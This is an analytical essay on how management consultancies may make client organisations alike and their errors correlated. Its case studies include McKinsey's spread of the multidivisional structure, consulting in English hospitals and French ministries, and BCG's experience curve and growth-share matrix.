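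The two models imply different remedies. A consultancy could prevent many wrong cascades by showing clients the evidence from earlier engagements, both good and bad. This would do less to stop managers from following their peers to protect their careers, since they are already ignoring evidence they have. Judging them on the quality of their reasons, rather than on how their results compare with their peers', would help more. Comparing owners who run their own companies with hired executives might help tell the models apart, because both can be caught in a cascade but owners have much less need to impress an employer.

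### The multidivisional structure

The multidivisional structure is the best-known organisational model that a consultancy took from one continent to another. A company that adopts it splits into semi-independent divisions, each responsible for a product or region. The divisions answer to a head office, which decides how much money each one gets and judges its results. DuPont and General Motors developed the structure in the 1920s.

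McKinsey began taking it to Europe in the late 1950s and opened a London office in 1959. Its British clients in the following decade included Shell and the chemicals company ICI, and later public bodies such as the Bank of England and the BBC. Christopher McKenna and Matthias Kipping have studied this history.

A divisional structure suits companies that make many different products, because no single production or sales department can manage them all well. Large European companies were diversifying at the time, and many would probably have adopted the structure eventually without McKinsey, as DuPont and General Motors had. For these companies, McKinsey may have affected the timing more than the outcome, so this is a less clear example of a common advisor making organisations alike than it first appears.

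The public bodies are better evidence because a central bank and a broadcaster have little in common with a chemicals company or with each other, and neither sells a range of products for profit. If they reorganised along similar lines after hiring the same consultancy, similar conditions are a less convincing explanation. But the managers of a public body may already have wanted it to look more like a modern company, and chosen McKinsey for that reason.

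The history of the multidivisional structure also doesn't show whether making firms more alike did any harm. If the structure was right for most of the companies that adopted it, McKinsey was also spreading good management.

### Consultants in American universities

Arthur describes a recent case in which the advice is better documented. In summer 2023 West Virginia University announced that it would close programmes including all its foreign-language teaching and its master's degree in public administration. Some of these programmes brought in more than they cost. The university had hired the consultancy rpk GROUP for about six months, on a contract worth up to $875,000. Other rpk GROUP clients, including Utica College and the Vermont state college system, had also made deep cuts.

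Arthur argues that West Virginia copied other universities in two steps, a process she calls metamimesis. Administrators choose a consultancy because similar institutions have used it, and the consultancy then recommends what it recommended to those institutions. It also cites them as evidence that the changes are normal. According to Arthur, the consultants did not consider alternatives such as campaigning for more public money or paying executives less.

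This mechanism is plausible, and it would raise r even if no university looked closely at another. But Arthur's evidence consists of contracts, websites and other documents, and she did not measure whether the clients of rpk GROUP became more alike than other universities did. A university short of money is more likely both to hire such a firm and to close programmes, so some of the same cuts would have followed without the firm. Arthur herself cites research in which universities did not imitate each other in the way the theory predicts.

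Researchers could test this by comparing pairs of universities in similar financial trouble, as they could with pairs of Belgian companies. Suppose the pairs initially shared 60% of their programmes. If the overlap rose to 75% for pairs that hired the same consultancy and to 70% for pairs that hired none, the shared advisor would account for at most five of the 15 points, and the rest would be due to pressures that affected everyone. If the overlap also rose to 75% for pairs that hired different consultancies, the consultancies were probably selling the same doctrine.

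The test could still mislead if universities that wanted similar changes had picked the same consultancy. Researchers could partly address this by looking at times when a consultancy changed its doctrine, for example after a merger or the departure of a senior partner. If its new clients then began making different choices while similar universities elsewhere did not, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the conditions universities faced.

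### Do clients all do the same thing?

Surveys that ask companies whether they use a technique may exaggerate how alike the companies are. A company with quality circles in every factory and a company with one circle in one factory can both say they have adopted them. Abrahamson, drawing on earlier sociologists, notes that managers can satisfy expectations by appearing to use an approved technique. If many managers only keep up appearances, their companies will sound alike but still make different decisions, and their errors will stay largely independent.

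The consultancies may also be less uniform than outsiders suppose. *Constructing Global Firms*, a study of four large international consultancies by Boussebaa, Morgan and Sturdy, found that conflicts between offices undermined managers' efforts to run each firm as a single global organisation. Clients in Madrid and Chicago may therefore get different advice from the same firm.

Furusten (2001), in *Consulting in Legoland*, questions whether the large American firms should be taken to represent consulting as a whole. According to *In the Shadow of American Stars*, a study from the same research centre in Stockholm, the average European consultancy had seven employees, and small local firms did most of the work. This is a good reason not to blame consultants for every similarity between European companies, but it is less relevant to big companies, the typical clients of McKinsey and BCG. If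 a few hundred of a country's largest companies act on the same mistaken advice, the consequences will be serious even if thousands of smaller ones have never heard it.

Adapting the advice also protects clients only if they change the part that is wrong. Two companies may set up their divisions differently but both assume that a head office can judge a business by its financial results, and both will have trouble if that assumption is wrong. BCG's growth-share matrix, which sorted a company's businesses by market growth and relative market share, has the same problem, because clients could enter different numbers but still apply the same rule.

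### When likeness does no harm

Defenders of consultants can reply that nobody should mind if firms become alike by adopting something that works. In the terms used so far, a high r matters little if p, each firm's chance of error, is close to zero. This is a fair point about many of the practices consultants teach.

Uniformity is less reassuring when a practice works only under certain conditions. Abrahamson mentions a technique that becomes popular because it solves a problem, then loses its value when circumstances change. At that point every company that adopted it has the same problem, though none was wrong to adopt it. Only companies that kept an older method, perhaps just out of stubbornness, could show the others whether that method now works better.

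Some advice is also worth less to a company when its rivals follow it too. Good accounts are just as useful either way, but if five companies follow the same sound advice to enter a promising market and all build factories there, prices may fall so far that none of them earns back its investment. Each client could have checked the advice carefully and found nothing wrong with it, unless it knew what the consultancy had told the other four.

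## The view that consultants serve managers and themselves

People who hold this view make two separate claims. The first is that consultants mostly provide legitimation, lending their authority to decisions that managers have already made. The second is that consultants serve their own interests by recommending whatever brings in more work. If the first claim is right, consultants have less influence than they appear to, but if the second is right, they may have more, because they can shape what their clients think they need.

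### Buying authority

Few researchers doubt that some legitimation occurs. *The management consultancy effect* (Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a widely recognised part of consultants' work, citing Christopher McKenna's 2006 history of the profession. Legitimation depends on clients trusting outsiders more than their own staff, a preference that Tanya Menon and the organisational theorist Jeffrey Pfeffer studied. A company's planning department may reach the same conclusion as McKinsey, but the board may discount the department's report because the department works for the chief executive.

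Managers can also use consultants as scapegoats for unpopular decisions, as Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond hollowing out*. MiP's *Management consultants make trusts less efficient, study finds* quotes Andrew Sturdy, who studies consulting at the University of Bristol, as saying that projects can be used to "force through existing decisions".

An endorsement is useful to a manager only if other people overestimate how independent it is. Suppose 70% of the plans that reach a board are good, and the board approves only plans it thinks are at least 80% likely to be good. A consultancy that endorses 90% of good plans and 80% of bad ones provides almost no information, since its endorsement raises the chance that a plan is good from 70% to only 72%. But if the board believes the consultancy endorses only 30% of bad plans, it will think an endorsed plan is 87.5% likely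 to be good and approve it. About 28% of the plans it approves this way will be bad.

If consultants endorse what each client's managers already wanted, boards stop fewer bad plans, so each firm's chance of error (p) rises. But unlike with a shared doctrine, the correlation between firms' errors (r) stays low, because managers at different firms want different things.

### How fees affect the advice

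When a client pays by the day, the consultancy earns more if the job takes longer. Suppose a job needs 100 days of a consultant's time, and each day costs the consultancy £1,000 and is charged at £1,500. The consultancy makes a profit of £50,000 if it finishes in 100 days and £60,000 if it takes 120. It gains from the extra days only if its staff would otherwise have been idle, so we should expect consultancies to pad jobs most when business is slow.

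A fixed fee of £150,000 reverses the incentive. The consultancy makes a profit of £30,000 if the work takes 120 days and £70,000 if it takes 80, even if it saved the time by not checking its figures.

The prospect of a follow-on project can outweigh both of these effects. If a second project would bring in £200,000 of profit, raising its chance from 20% to 40% is worth £40,000, four times the gain from padding. The consultancy therefore has good reason to find another problem and to please the manager who would sign the next contract. This connects the two claims, because endorsing what a manager already wants is a good way to be hired again. Advisors on executive pay have a similar conflict of interest.

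Fees tied to results don't necessarily solve the problem, because they reward whatever the contract measures. With a fee of 20% of first-year savings, a consultancy would earn £200,000 from a plan that saves £1 million in the first year and costs £1.5 million later. It would earn only £40,000 from a plan that saves £200,000 a year for ten years. Measuring savings over a longer period would help, but it would also make it harder to tell how much of the saving was due to the consultants.

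Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues write in *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* that public bodies rely more on open-ended payment for consultants' time than on fixed prices or payment by results. In *Rethinking the Governance of External Consultancy in the Public Sector*, Sturdy, Kirkpatrick and Veronesi (2025) write that sales-driven incentives and commercial secrecy make it harder to hold consultants to account.

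Consultants can also create demand for their services without being dishonest. Sturdy and colleagues draw on a model by Ernst and Kieser in which managers hire consultants to feel in control in an uncertain situation. The feeling fades once the consultants leave and new questions come up, so the managers hire consultants again.

### The argument of *The Big Con*

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington made the best-known case against the industry in *The Big Con* (2023). They argue that consultancies, mostly by legal means, give the impression of creating more value than they do and charge accordingly.

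Their argument about governments rests on the idea that organisations learn by doing. When a ministry pays a consultancy to plan a reform, the consultants gain the experience and take it with them. The next time, the ministry has fewer people who could do the work, or even write a sensible contract and judge the bids. It therefore hires consultants again, and its abilities decline further.

If this view is right, consulting should do little for efficiency, clients who pay for it should go on to spend more on it, and their own capacity should shrink. Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and their colleagues have tested versions of all three predictions on English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run the country's hospitals.

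### Consultants in English hospitals

Kirkpatrick and colleagues' study of efficiency covered nearly all acute hospital trusts from 2009/10 to 2012/13, between 120 and 128 a year. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants. The researchers measured efficiency with an official index that compares each trust's costs with the national average for the same mix of treatments. An index of 110 means costs are 10% above average.

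Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient. Each extra £100,000 was associated with a rise of about 0.08 points in the index, so a trust with average consulting spending would have costs about 1% higher than a similar trust with none. Patients' ratings of their care were no different.

The researchers also looked at total spending per bed and reported that costs rose by about £880 for every £100,000 spent on consultants. This figure appears to be a thousand times too small, because their cost measure is in thousands of pounds. Their estimate implies an extra £1,170 per bed, or about £880,000 for an average trust with 751 beds.

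It is hard to believe that advice alone explains the corrected figure, which would mean that each £1 spent on consulting added nearly £9 to a trust's costs. Even using the official index, each £1 would have added more than £2. It seems more likely that some trusts had high costs for reasons the study did not capture, and that the same reasons led them to hire consultants.

The simplest such explanation is reverse causation, in which trusts in financial trouble call in consultants. To address this, Kirkpatrick and colleagues controlled for each trust's efficiency in the previous year. They also found a similar result when they used the previous year's consulting spending, and found that inefficiency did not significantly predict how much a trust spent on consultants.

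These checks help but don't settle the matter. Both efficiency and consulting spending change slowly, so a trust with a lasting problem will look inefficient and spend heavily year after year, whichever came first. Managers who see a deficit coming may also hire consultants before it appears in the figures. The researchers were reassured by how well their model predicted efficiency, but a model can predict well even when it attributes an effect to the wrong variable.

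Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim by the Management Consultancies Association, the British trade body, that clients get back £6 on average for every £1 they spend. For that to be true of these hospitals in the period studied, even the smaller estimate would have to be biased by more than £8 for every £1 spent.

In *Policy & Politics authors call for a moratorium* (2018), Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and Veronesi asked the health secretary to stop the use of consultants in the health service until it had effective governance. Their evidence supports better record keeping more strongly than it supports a ban. In *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Policy & Politics, 2018), the team had already put some of the blame on politicians and managers who buy badly and then fail to carry out even good advice.

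### Does consulting create its own demand?

Sturdy and colleagues used the same four years of data to ask whether spending on consultants leads to more spending on them later. If one trust spent £1 million more on consultants than a similar trust in one year, it spent between £520,000 and £590,000 more the next year. The researchers called this demand inflation.

The spending is better described as persistent than as self-reinforcing. If a little over half of any difference in spending survives each year, a gap of £1 million shrinks to about £170,000 after three years, whereas self-reinforcing spending would make the gap grow. Total spending did rise sharply, and in the team's later data average spending per trust almost trebled between 2008/09 and 2013/14, but an effect that fades at this rate cannot explain the increase by itself.

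Trusts that spent more on consultants also contracted out more of their cleaning, maintenance and similar services. An extra £1 million of consulting was associated with an outsourcing share about 1.3 percentage points higher, and the average share was 36%. The figures are equally consistent with consultants recommending the outsourcing (influence) and with trusts hiring consultants to help with outsourcing they had already chosen (legitimation).

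The third study most directly tests the claim that clients lose their own capacity. Kirkpatrick and colleagues followed about 125 trusts a year for six years and found no sign that spending on consultants reduced the number of managers. Trusts with proportionally more managers spent more on consultants, which suggests that managers hire them to supplement their own work. But trusts spent less where a larger share of their managers did planning and other work that resembles consulting. A rise of one percentage point in that share, roughly one person in an average trust, went with about 4% less spending.

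This is evidence against a crude version of the argument in *The Big Con*, that consultants replace staff. Mazzucato and Collington are more concerned with what the staff can do. A trust might keep all its managers while they forget how to plan a reform, and a head count would not reveal that. The finding about in-house planners supports their remedy, which is for governments to rebuild their own expertise.

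### The French inquiry

In 2022 the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, published the results of a four-month inquiry into consultancies' influence on government. The inquiry used its powers to hear witnesses under oath and obtain documents. According to the inquiry, ministries' spending on consultants more than doubled in three years (Sénat, 2022). France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, later arrived at much lower figures, as reported in Vie publique's *Le recours à des cabinets de conseil* (2023).

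| Year | Sénat, all ministries (€m) | Cour des comptes, civil ministries (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 379.1 | about 100 |
| 2019 | 539.3 | – |
| 2020 | 617.7 | – |
| 2021 | 893.9 | over 230 |
| 2022 | – | 200 |

The auditors left out the armed forces. They probably also defined consulting more narrowly than the Sénat did, since half of the Sénat's total for 2021 was for work outside what it called the most strategic advice. Both sets of figures show a steep rise. The auditors could find no coherent overall explanation for the rise, but they calculated that consulting was only about 0.06% of state spending in 2021.

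The Sénat's *L'influence des cabinets de conseil sur les politiques publiques*, the inquiry's official summary, describes how some consulting assignments grew. In March 2020 a health official expected to pay the logistics consultancy Citwell about €50,000 for 15 days' work on supplying face masks. Citwell's work later expanded to include gowns, intensive-care drugs and vaccines. McKinsey received four successive orders, worth €3.88 million, to help with a reform of housing benefit after the benefits agency's computer systems proved inadequate. Consultancies also worked free of charge for the president's office and the finance ministry, which the Sénat considered a way to win paid work later.

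Follow-on orders do not prove that consultants manufactured the demand. Nobody in March 2020 knew how long the pandemic would last, and the housing ministry said the consultants' technical skill had been decisive. The Sénat's argument that the state depends on consultants is most convincing in computing, where the state expected to pay two firms €82 million between 2017 and 2026 to help run its speed cameras. A government that cannot run a system without its supplier has little choice about renewing the contract. Ministries seem to have more freedom over strategy advice. The prime minister asked them in January 2022 to cut spending on it by 15% that year, and consulting spending, which the auditors defined more broadly, fell by about 13%.

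The government replied that it had nothing to hide and had strictly followed procurement rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Cabinets de conseil, la riposte de l'exécutif*. The same article reports that the €893.9 million went to some 2,000 firms, so although the French state may have come to depend on consultants in general, it was not taking all its advice from one firm.

### The industry's reply

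Consultants can answer that clients would not keep coming back if the work were poor. Studies cited by Sturdy and colleagues put repeat business at between 50% and 70% of consultancies' projects. But consulting is a credence good, meaning that buyers find it hard to judge even after using it. The decision to come back also rests with a manager, and a manager who wanted support for a decision may be well satisfied with advice that did nothing for the organisation.

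Fear of losing its reputation will deter a consultancy from padding its bills or inventing problems only if other clients would hear about it. French officials did assess some projects, and complained in one case of a lack of rigour in both form and substance, but the public learned of this through a parliamentary inquiry. The Sénat proposed that the state evaluate every project and publish a list of its contracts each year. Cour des comptes (2025) found that French local authorities mostly gave weak reasons for using outside firms and did not systematically check whether the work had been useful.

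The industry's best answer is that clients can refuse to hire consultants. Kirkpatrick and colleagues agree that hiring them is rarely compulsory, and most of the Belgian companies that made a first large purchase had stopped buying within a year, so it is difficult to call those companies addicted. The argument is weaker for a public body that has lost the staff who could do the work, or whose computer systems only the supplier understands.

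### Telling legitimation from influence

Readers of a consultant's report can rarely tell whose idea it contains. In 2019 the French government paid McKinsey €327,060 to examine who should run a new system of employers' unemployment contributions. McKinsey set out four options and recommended one. The French Senate argued that ranking options gives consultancies real influence, because it leaves officials less room to choose. But it found that consultancies rank options with officials' agreement, and sometimes at their request. Officials may have told McKinsey which option they preferred, in which case the ranking served to legitimise their choice, but the report would look the same either way.

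Hidden work is better evidence of why clients hire consultants. During the pandemic McKinsey stayed "behind the scene", and its documents carried the government's logo. A ministry that wanted to use McKinsey's authority in public would have shown the firm's name. The ministry probably wanted extra staff or expertise, although officials who knew that McKinsey had written the documents may still have given them more weight.

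A better test would be to have managers rank their options in confidence before any consultant arrives. A match between their first choice and the recommendation would not be enough to show legitimation, because both might be right. Researchers would also need clients that are assigned to consultancies by rota, as a government could arrange under a contract with several suppliers. If the recommendations followed the managers' first choice regardless of the consultancy, that would point to legitimation. If they varied with the consultancy and clients acted on them, the consultancies would be influencing decisions. It would also help to know how often clients shelved unwelcome advice or hired another firm after receiving it.

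Even this test could miss earlier influence. In January 2022 EY published proposals for the next presidential term that raised the possibility of using digital technology to eliminate 150,000 civil service posts. If an official came to favour job cuts after reading the proposals and then hired a consultancy to plan the cuts, the official would count under the test as having already decided.

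## BCG's experience curve and growth-share matrix

Between 1966 and 1970 BCG developed a rule for deciding which of a company's businesses deserve more money. By 1979 nearly half of the largest American industrial companies were using this rule or a similar one to some extent. Because BCG published its reasoning and researchers later tested the rule on managers and business students, this is one of the few cases where we can examine in detail whether one advisor's doctrine led many firms into the same error.

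### The experience curve

Manufacturers had long known that workers get faster at a repetitive job. Henderson's *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* says that the labour needed per unit typically fell by 10% to 15% each time the number of units made to date doubled. In 1966 BCG claimed that a product's total cost falls in a similar way, and called the pattern the experience curve.

Let C(n) be the cost, after inflation, of the nth unit a firm makes. Then

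C(n) = C(1) × n^(−a),

where a measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−a). On what is known as an 80% curve, this factor is 0.8, so a is about 0.32. A firm with four times a rival's cumulative output is two doublings ahead, and its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the rival's. If the price just covers the rival's costs, the larger firm keeps 36% of it as profit. Henderson's 1974 essay for BCG's *Perspectives* series, *The Experience Curve—Reviewed*, put the usual fall at 20% to 30% per doubling. At 30%, the larger firm's cost would be only 49% of its rival's.

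BCG's main early evidence came from semiconductors. Its consultants compared prices with the industry's accumulated output and found that many inflation-adjusted prices fell by about 25% each time that output doubled. Other prices stayed flat for years and then dropped steeply.

These figures were industry prices rather than individual firms' costs, so they only weakly support the claim that matters most to strategy, that a firm's costs depend on its own output. Suppose an industry's output grows by 20% a year, and better machinery that anyone can buy lowers costs by 5.7% a year. A graph of cost against accumulated output will show a perfect 80% curve, even though experience contributes nothing and the largest firm has no advantage. Henderson also published a graph that tracked individual firms' output, using confidential information from General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers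 that antitrust litigation had made public. This graph is more relevant, but it covers only three companies.

Henderson admitted that nobody had adequately explained the effect, but he claimed to find it in "any business, any industry, any cost element, anywhere", and wrote that its absence was almost a warning of mismanagement. That made the claim hard to refute, because BCG could always blame the managers when a firm's costs did not fall.

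### From the curve to the matrix

If the curve holds and market shares are stable, the firm with the largest share has the most experience, the lowest costs and the highest profits. A company with several businesses should therefore try to lead in each of its markets and leave those where it can't.

Whether a firm can afford to lead its market depends on how fast the market is growing. In a fast-growing market, a firm can gain share by winning most of the new customers. A BCG vice-president quoted in *Competition and Business Strategy in Historical Perspective* (Ghemawat, 2002) pointed out that in a slow-growing market, it has to take customers from competitors, who are likely to fight back. Experience also accumulates faster in a fast-growing market. On an 80% curve, costs fall by about 5.7% a year if cumulative output grows by 20% a year, but by only 0.6% if it grows by 2%.

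Catching up is still slow. *Experience curves as a planning tool. Part 2* (Robinson, 1982) cites a calculation for a firm with 6% of a market that grows by 8% a year, where the leader has 24%. The firm would have to grow by 26% a year for nine years to match the leader's sales. Even then, its cumulative output would be smaller, so its costs would be higher according to BCG's theory.

BCG turned this reasoning into a chart with four boxes, the growth-share matrix. One axis shows market growth, and the other shows relative market share, a business's share divided by that of its largest competitor.

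| Market growth | Relative share | Name | Cash | BCG's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Star | Earns a lot, needs a lot | Invest to keep the lead |
| Low | High | Cash cow | Earns more than it needs | Take cash out for other businesses |
| High | Low | Question mark | Needs more than it earns | Invest to win the lead, or give up |
| Low | Low | Dog | Earns little | Sell or close |

A company should have a mix of businesses, with cash cows funding stars and the most promising question marks. When a star's market slows down, the star becomes a cash cow and funds the next star.

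The matrix is easy to use because it leaves so much out. It uses relative market share as a proxy for relative cost, and it doesn't show what a particular investment would earn. Henderson claimed that a single chart with a five-year projection was enough to tell a company's profitability (Madsen, 2017, *Not dead yet*). He is also said to have described BCG's work as "the business of selling powerful oversimplifications".

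### How widely companies used it

More than 100 large American companies were using the matrix by 1972, according to a source that Madsen cites. Interest grew after the 1973 oil crisis, when capital seemed scarce and many companies had to abandon their long-range plans. In a survey that Ghemawat reports, Philippe Haspeslagh concluded that 45% of the Fortune 500 industrial companies had introduced portfolio planning to some extent by 1979. Portfolio planning is the general name for methods like the matrix that sort a company's businesses.

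Later writers sometimes treat that figure as the share of companies using BCG's matrix, but it includes other firms' versions. BCG estimates that about half of the Fortune 500 used its matrix or approaches based on it at the peak. Neither figure shows how many companies bought or sold a business because of the box it was in.

Almost every major consultancy used some kind of portfolio analysis in the 1970s. General Electric decided that the two measures in BCG's matrix were too few to set priorities by, so in 1971 it asked McKinsey for help. McKinsey produced a nine-box matrix that used about a dozen measures of how attractive an industry was and another dozen of how strong the business was. Having more measures made the method less crude than BCG's, but McKinsey did not specify how much weight each should have, so managers had more room to arrive at the answer they wanted. Arthur D. Little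 and the chemicals arm of Shell had matrices too.

Business schools spread BCG's matrix to companies that had never hired a strategy consultancy. Armstrong and Brodie (1994), in *Effects of portfolio planning methods on decision making*, cite a survey of teachers at 34 British business schools. All the schools taught the matrix, usually without discussing warnings about it. Armstrong and Brodie also surveyed MBA students in three countries. Two thirds thought the matrix would improve decisions in some circumstances, but they could not describe those circumstances, and most gave a textbook or instructor as their evidence.

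### Did the matrices agree?

If all these matrices had given the same answers, the correlation between firms' errors (r) would have been high. In 1983, Wind, Mahajan and Swire tested whether portfolio methods agreed by applying four of them to 15 business units of one Fortune 500 company. Ghemawat reports that only one unit fell into the same class under all four methods, and only five did under three of the four.

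This is hardly better than chance. If each method had sorted the 15 units at random into three equally common classes, we would expect about 0.6 units to match under all four methods and 4.4 under exactly three.

If each unit has one correct class, the result means that for 14 of the 15 units, at least one method must have been wrong. It also means that two similar companies using different matrices would often have received different advice, so they would not necessarily have made the same mistakes. The resulting decisions were therefore less alike than the popularity of portfolio planning suggests. The study covered only one company, though, and other companies' units may have been easier to classify.

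Companies that used BCG's own version had more in common, but they could still define markets differently. A sports car maker might have half of the sports car market and 1% of the whole car market, so it could be a star or a dog depending on which definition its managers chose.

### An experiment on managers and students

Armstrong and Brodie tested whether people would follow the matrix even when it was plainly wrong. Between 1985 and 1990, they and four colleagues gave an investment problem to 1,015 people in six countries. The participants were undergraduates, MBA students with work experience, and middle managers taking courses.

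Each participant had to choose one of two projects for a company whose stated aim was to maximise profits. The first was a cheaper way of making Digits, a product with a small share of a market that was not growing (a dog). It would cost $1.5 million and save $500,000 a year for ten years. The second was an advertising campaign for Sunbars, the leading product in a market growing by 20% a year (a star). It would cost $1.8 million and earn $400,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second and $100,000 in each of the next eight. Neither project would affect the company's other products.

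Net present value (NPV) is the value today of a project's future income, minus its cost. At 12% a year, the rate in the materials that some participants received, the two values in millions of dollars are

- Digits: −1.5 + 0.5 × 5.650 = **+1.33**
- Sunbars: −1.8 + 0.4/1.12 + 0.3/1.12² + 0.1 × 4.968/1.12² = **−0.81**

The figures 5.650 and 4.968 are the present values of $1 a year for ten and eight years. Even without discounting, Sunbars would return only $1.5 million of the $1.8 million spent on it.

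Armstrong and Brodie gave some participants a textbook description of BCG's matrix, gave others a description of NPV, and gave a control group neither.

| Description received | Participants | Chose the losing project |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's matrix | 296 | 63.5% |
| None | 228 | 44.7% |
| NPV | 232 | 37.1% |

Describing the matrix to participants therefore raised the error rate by about 19 percentage points. The effect on those who used it was probably larger, because many participants who received the description ignored it. Of the participants who used the matrix, 86.8% chose the losing project, compared with 15.3% of those who calculated profits. Some of that gap may reflect who chose each method, since people who liked the matrix may have been more inclined to pick Sunbars anyway. Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives a fairer estimate. The description raised use of the matrix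 from about 9% to 58%, so if it changed only the choices of those extra users, using the matrix raised their chance of error by about 38 points.

An error rate of this size makes it more likely that many firms will make the same mistake, even if their managers never speak to one another. If ten managers face the same problem and each has a 44.7% chance of choosing the losing project, the chance that all ten choose it is 0.03%. That chance rises to about 1% if each manager's error rate is 63.5%, and to 24% if it is 86.8%.

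Teaching managers a sound method alongside the matrix made little difference in a smaller trial with 118 middle managers. Armstrong and Brodie gave one group both the matrix and a method based on profits, and 60% of that group chose the losing project, compared with 62% of those who had only the matrix. The groups, of about 40 people each, may have been too small to reveal a moderate benefit. Armstrong and Brodie suspect that the matrix appeals to people because it supports their existing intuition that a company should back its best products. That would also explain why so many in the control group chose Sunbars without being given the matrix.

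Armstrong and Brodie acknowledged that the matrix could not have helped in this task, because they wrote the problem so that the matrix pointed to the wrong answer. Neither they nor the colleagues they challenged could devise a case in which it would produce a better decision. The experiment therefore shows that many people will follow the matrix against clear figures, but not how often it misleads companies. Real managers rarely have such reliable forecasts, so they might have more need of a simple rule, though Armstrong and Brodie expected that they would also follow it more blindly.

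Armstrong and Brodie cite two other findings that suggest the conflict was not rare. In a study by Hambrick and colleagues, dogs were the most common type of product, and many made high profits. A field study by Capon and colleagues found that companies using BCG's matrix reported a lower return on capital than those that did not, but struggling companies may have been more likely to use it.

### When every rival seeks the largest share

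In the experiment, the advice was wrong for anyone who took it. BCG's advice to seek the largest share could also fail because competitors followed it.

Suppose three firms can each make 30,000 tonnes of a chemical a year, and demand is about to reach 100,000 tonnes a year. Each firm considers expanding to 40,000 tonnes, which would be 40% of the market. The price is £1,000 a tonne. Materials and energy cost £300 for each tonne made, and plant costs £600 a year for each tonne of capacity, whether or not the firm uses it. If total capacity exceeds demand, each firm sells in proportion to its capacity.

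| Firms that expand | Total capacity (tonnes) | Annual profit of each firm that expands | Annual profit of each firm that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | – | £3.0m |
| 1 | 100,000 | £4.0m | £3.0m |
| 2 | 110,000 | £1.5m | £1.1m |
| 3 | 120,000 | −£0.7m | – |

A firm that expands alone raises its profit from £3 million to £4 million. If all three expand, each sells 33,300 tonnes and loses £0.7 million. If they also cut prices by 10% to fill their plants, each loses £4 million. Expansion raises a firm's profit only if neither rival expands. A firm that knew one of the others was expanding would earn more by holding back.

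If three firms expand equally, their cumulative output is equal, so the experience curve gives none of them a cost advantage over the others. Their costs may all fall, but competition will force them to pass most of the saving on to customers. The public can therefore benefit from what is a collective failure for the firms.

BCG understood much of this. In a 1974 essay, Henderson described competitors racing each other down the cost curve and said that usually only the fastest growing would keep its profit margin. Ghemawat, a critic of the experience curve in the 1980s, lists among the curve's faults stalemate between competitors following the same rule.

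### Races for market share

The closest thing to a record of such races involving BCG's clients comes from calculators and power tools. Henderson said that BCG had developed the experience curve in work for clients such as Texas Instruments and Black & Decker. Robinson describes how both companies later cut prices to gain share. Black & Decker cut prices in the American chain saw market in 1974 and gained 20 percentage points. Its main competitors cut theirs the next year and lost heavily. Texas Instruments won most of the calculator market but was still prepared to accept heavy losses to keep it. It gave up on watches after electronic components, which it made cheaply, had become a minor part of their cost.

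Robinson does not say whether BCG recommended these price cuts or advised the competitors. On this evidence, the chain saw case is closer to the second row of the table than to the last, because one firm moved first and did well. The advice was bad for Black & Decker's rivals, but there is no sign that they had all received it.

General Electric and RCA set market-share targets that were out of reach from the start. Around 1970 General Electric had 4% of the mainframe computer market and decided it needed 15%, while RCA had about 3% and decided it needed 10%. IBM held 69%. RCA's plan required about $1.3 billion over five years, but the whole company could raise only about $120 million a year. Both companies soon left the industry.

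Overcapacity in European heavy industry is a better documented example of many firms making the same mistake. In the introduction to the collection *Managing Excess Capacity*, Baden-Fuller (1990) describes how makers of chemicals, steel and synthetic fibres expanded in the 1970s based on forecasts from the fast-growing 1960s. They built even more than those forecasts justified, because each hoped to pre-empt its competitors and believed that a larger market share would bring higher profits. Baden-Fuller notes that BCG's writings, which stressed the link between share and profit, were "widely accepted".

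That is some evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that BCG advised the companies that overbuilt, or that companies using its methods overbuilt more than others. Large new plants had lower unit costs, so managers had a reason to build them even without a consultant's advice. Producers in poorer countries and the Eastern bloc were also expanding, often with lower wages and government subsidies.

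BCG's matrix might even have prevented some of the overbuilding if the forecasts had been right, because it advised companies to take cash out of a leading business in a slow-growing market. But a steelmaker that expected growth to resume would have classed its mills as stars and invested in them. BCG's doctrine probably made the shared forecasting error more expensive by giving companies another reason to build, though nobody has measured by how much.

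Much of the later damage had another cause. Once an industry had too much capacity, each company hoped a competitor would close a plant first. In Baden-Fuller's illustration, two firms lose 1.5 and 1.0 if both stay, but earn 3.0 and 2.0 respectively if the other leaves. Both may hold on for years, even after they stop believing a larger share is worth the cost.

The makers of DRAM, the main memory chip in computers, competed for market share in a similar way much later. *The Chicken Game and the Amplified Semiconductor Cycle* (Lee, 2015) describes how they expanded rapidly from 2006 and kept investing as prices fell. They lost $8 billion in the first three quarters of 2008, and two large producers eventually left the industry. Samsung, which had the lowest costs, came out stronger, much as Henderson's theory would predict. Lee argues that the firms kept investing because decades of competition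 had taught them that those who failed to cut costs as fast as their rivals did not survive. Firms can learn this without a consultant, so a race for share is not in itself a sign that the competitors had a common advisor.

### The matrix's defenders and its decline

The best argument for the matrix is that managers might make even worse decisions without it. Armstrong and Brodie mention a powerful manager who wants to keep putting money into a dying division, and might stop if a chart showed that the division was a dog. BCG argues that business units in the 1970s often kept and reinvested whatever they earned, so head offices needed some reason to move the money elsewhere. In Haspeslagh's survey, almost all users thought portfolio planning had helped them, but they had no way of knowing how they would have done without it.

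Critics were attacking both ideas by the late 1970s. William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne had already warned in 1974 that a company intent on lowering the cost of one product becomes less able to change it, as Henry Ford found when General Motors began offering more variety. In 1979 Fred Gluck, who led McKinsey's strategy practice, said that "packaged" techniques had often only fine-tuned what companies were already doing. In 1980 Abernathy and Robert Hayes argued that portfolio analysis led managers to avoid financial risk instead of making long-term investments in technology. Conglomerates, the companies with the most use for the matrix, went out of fashion in the 1980s.

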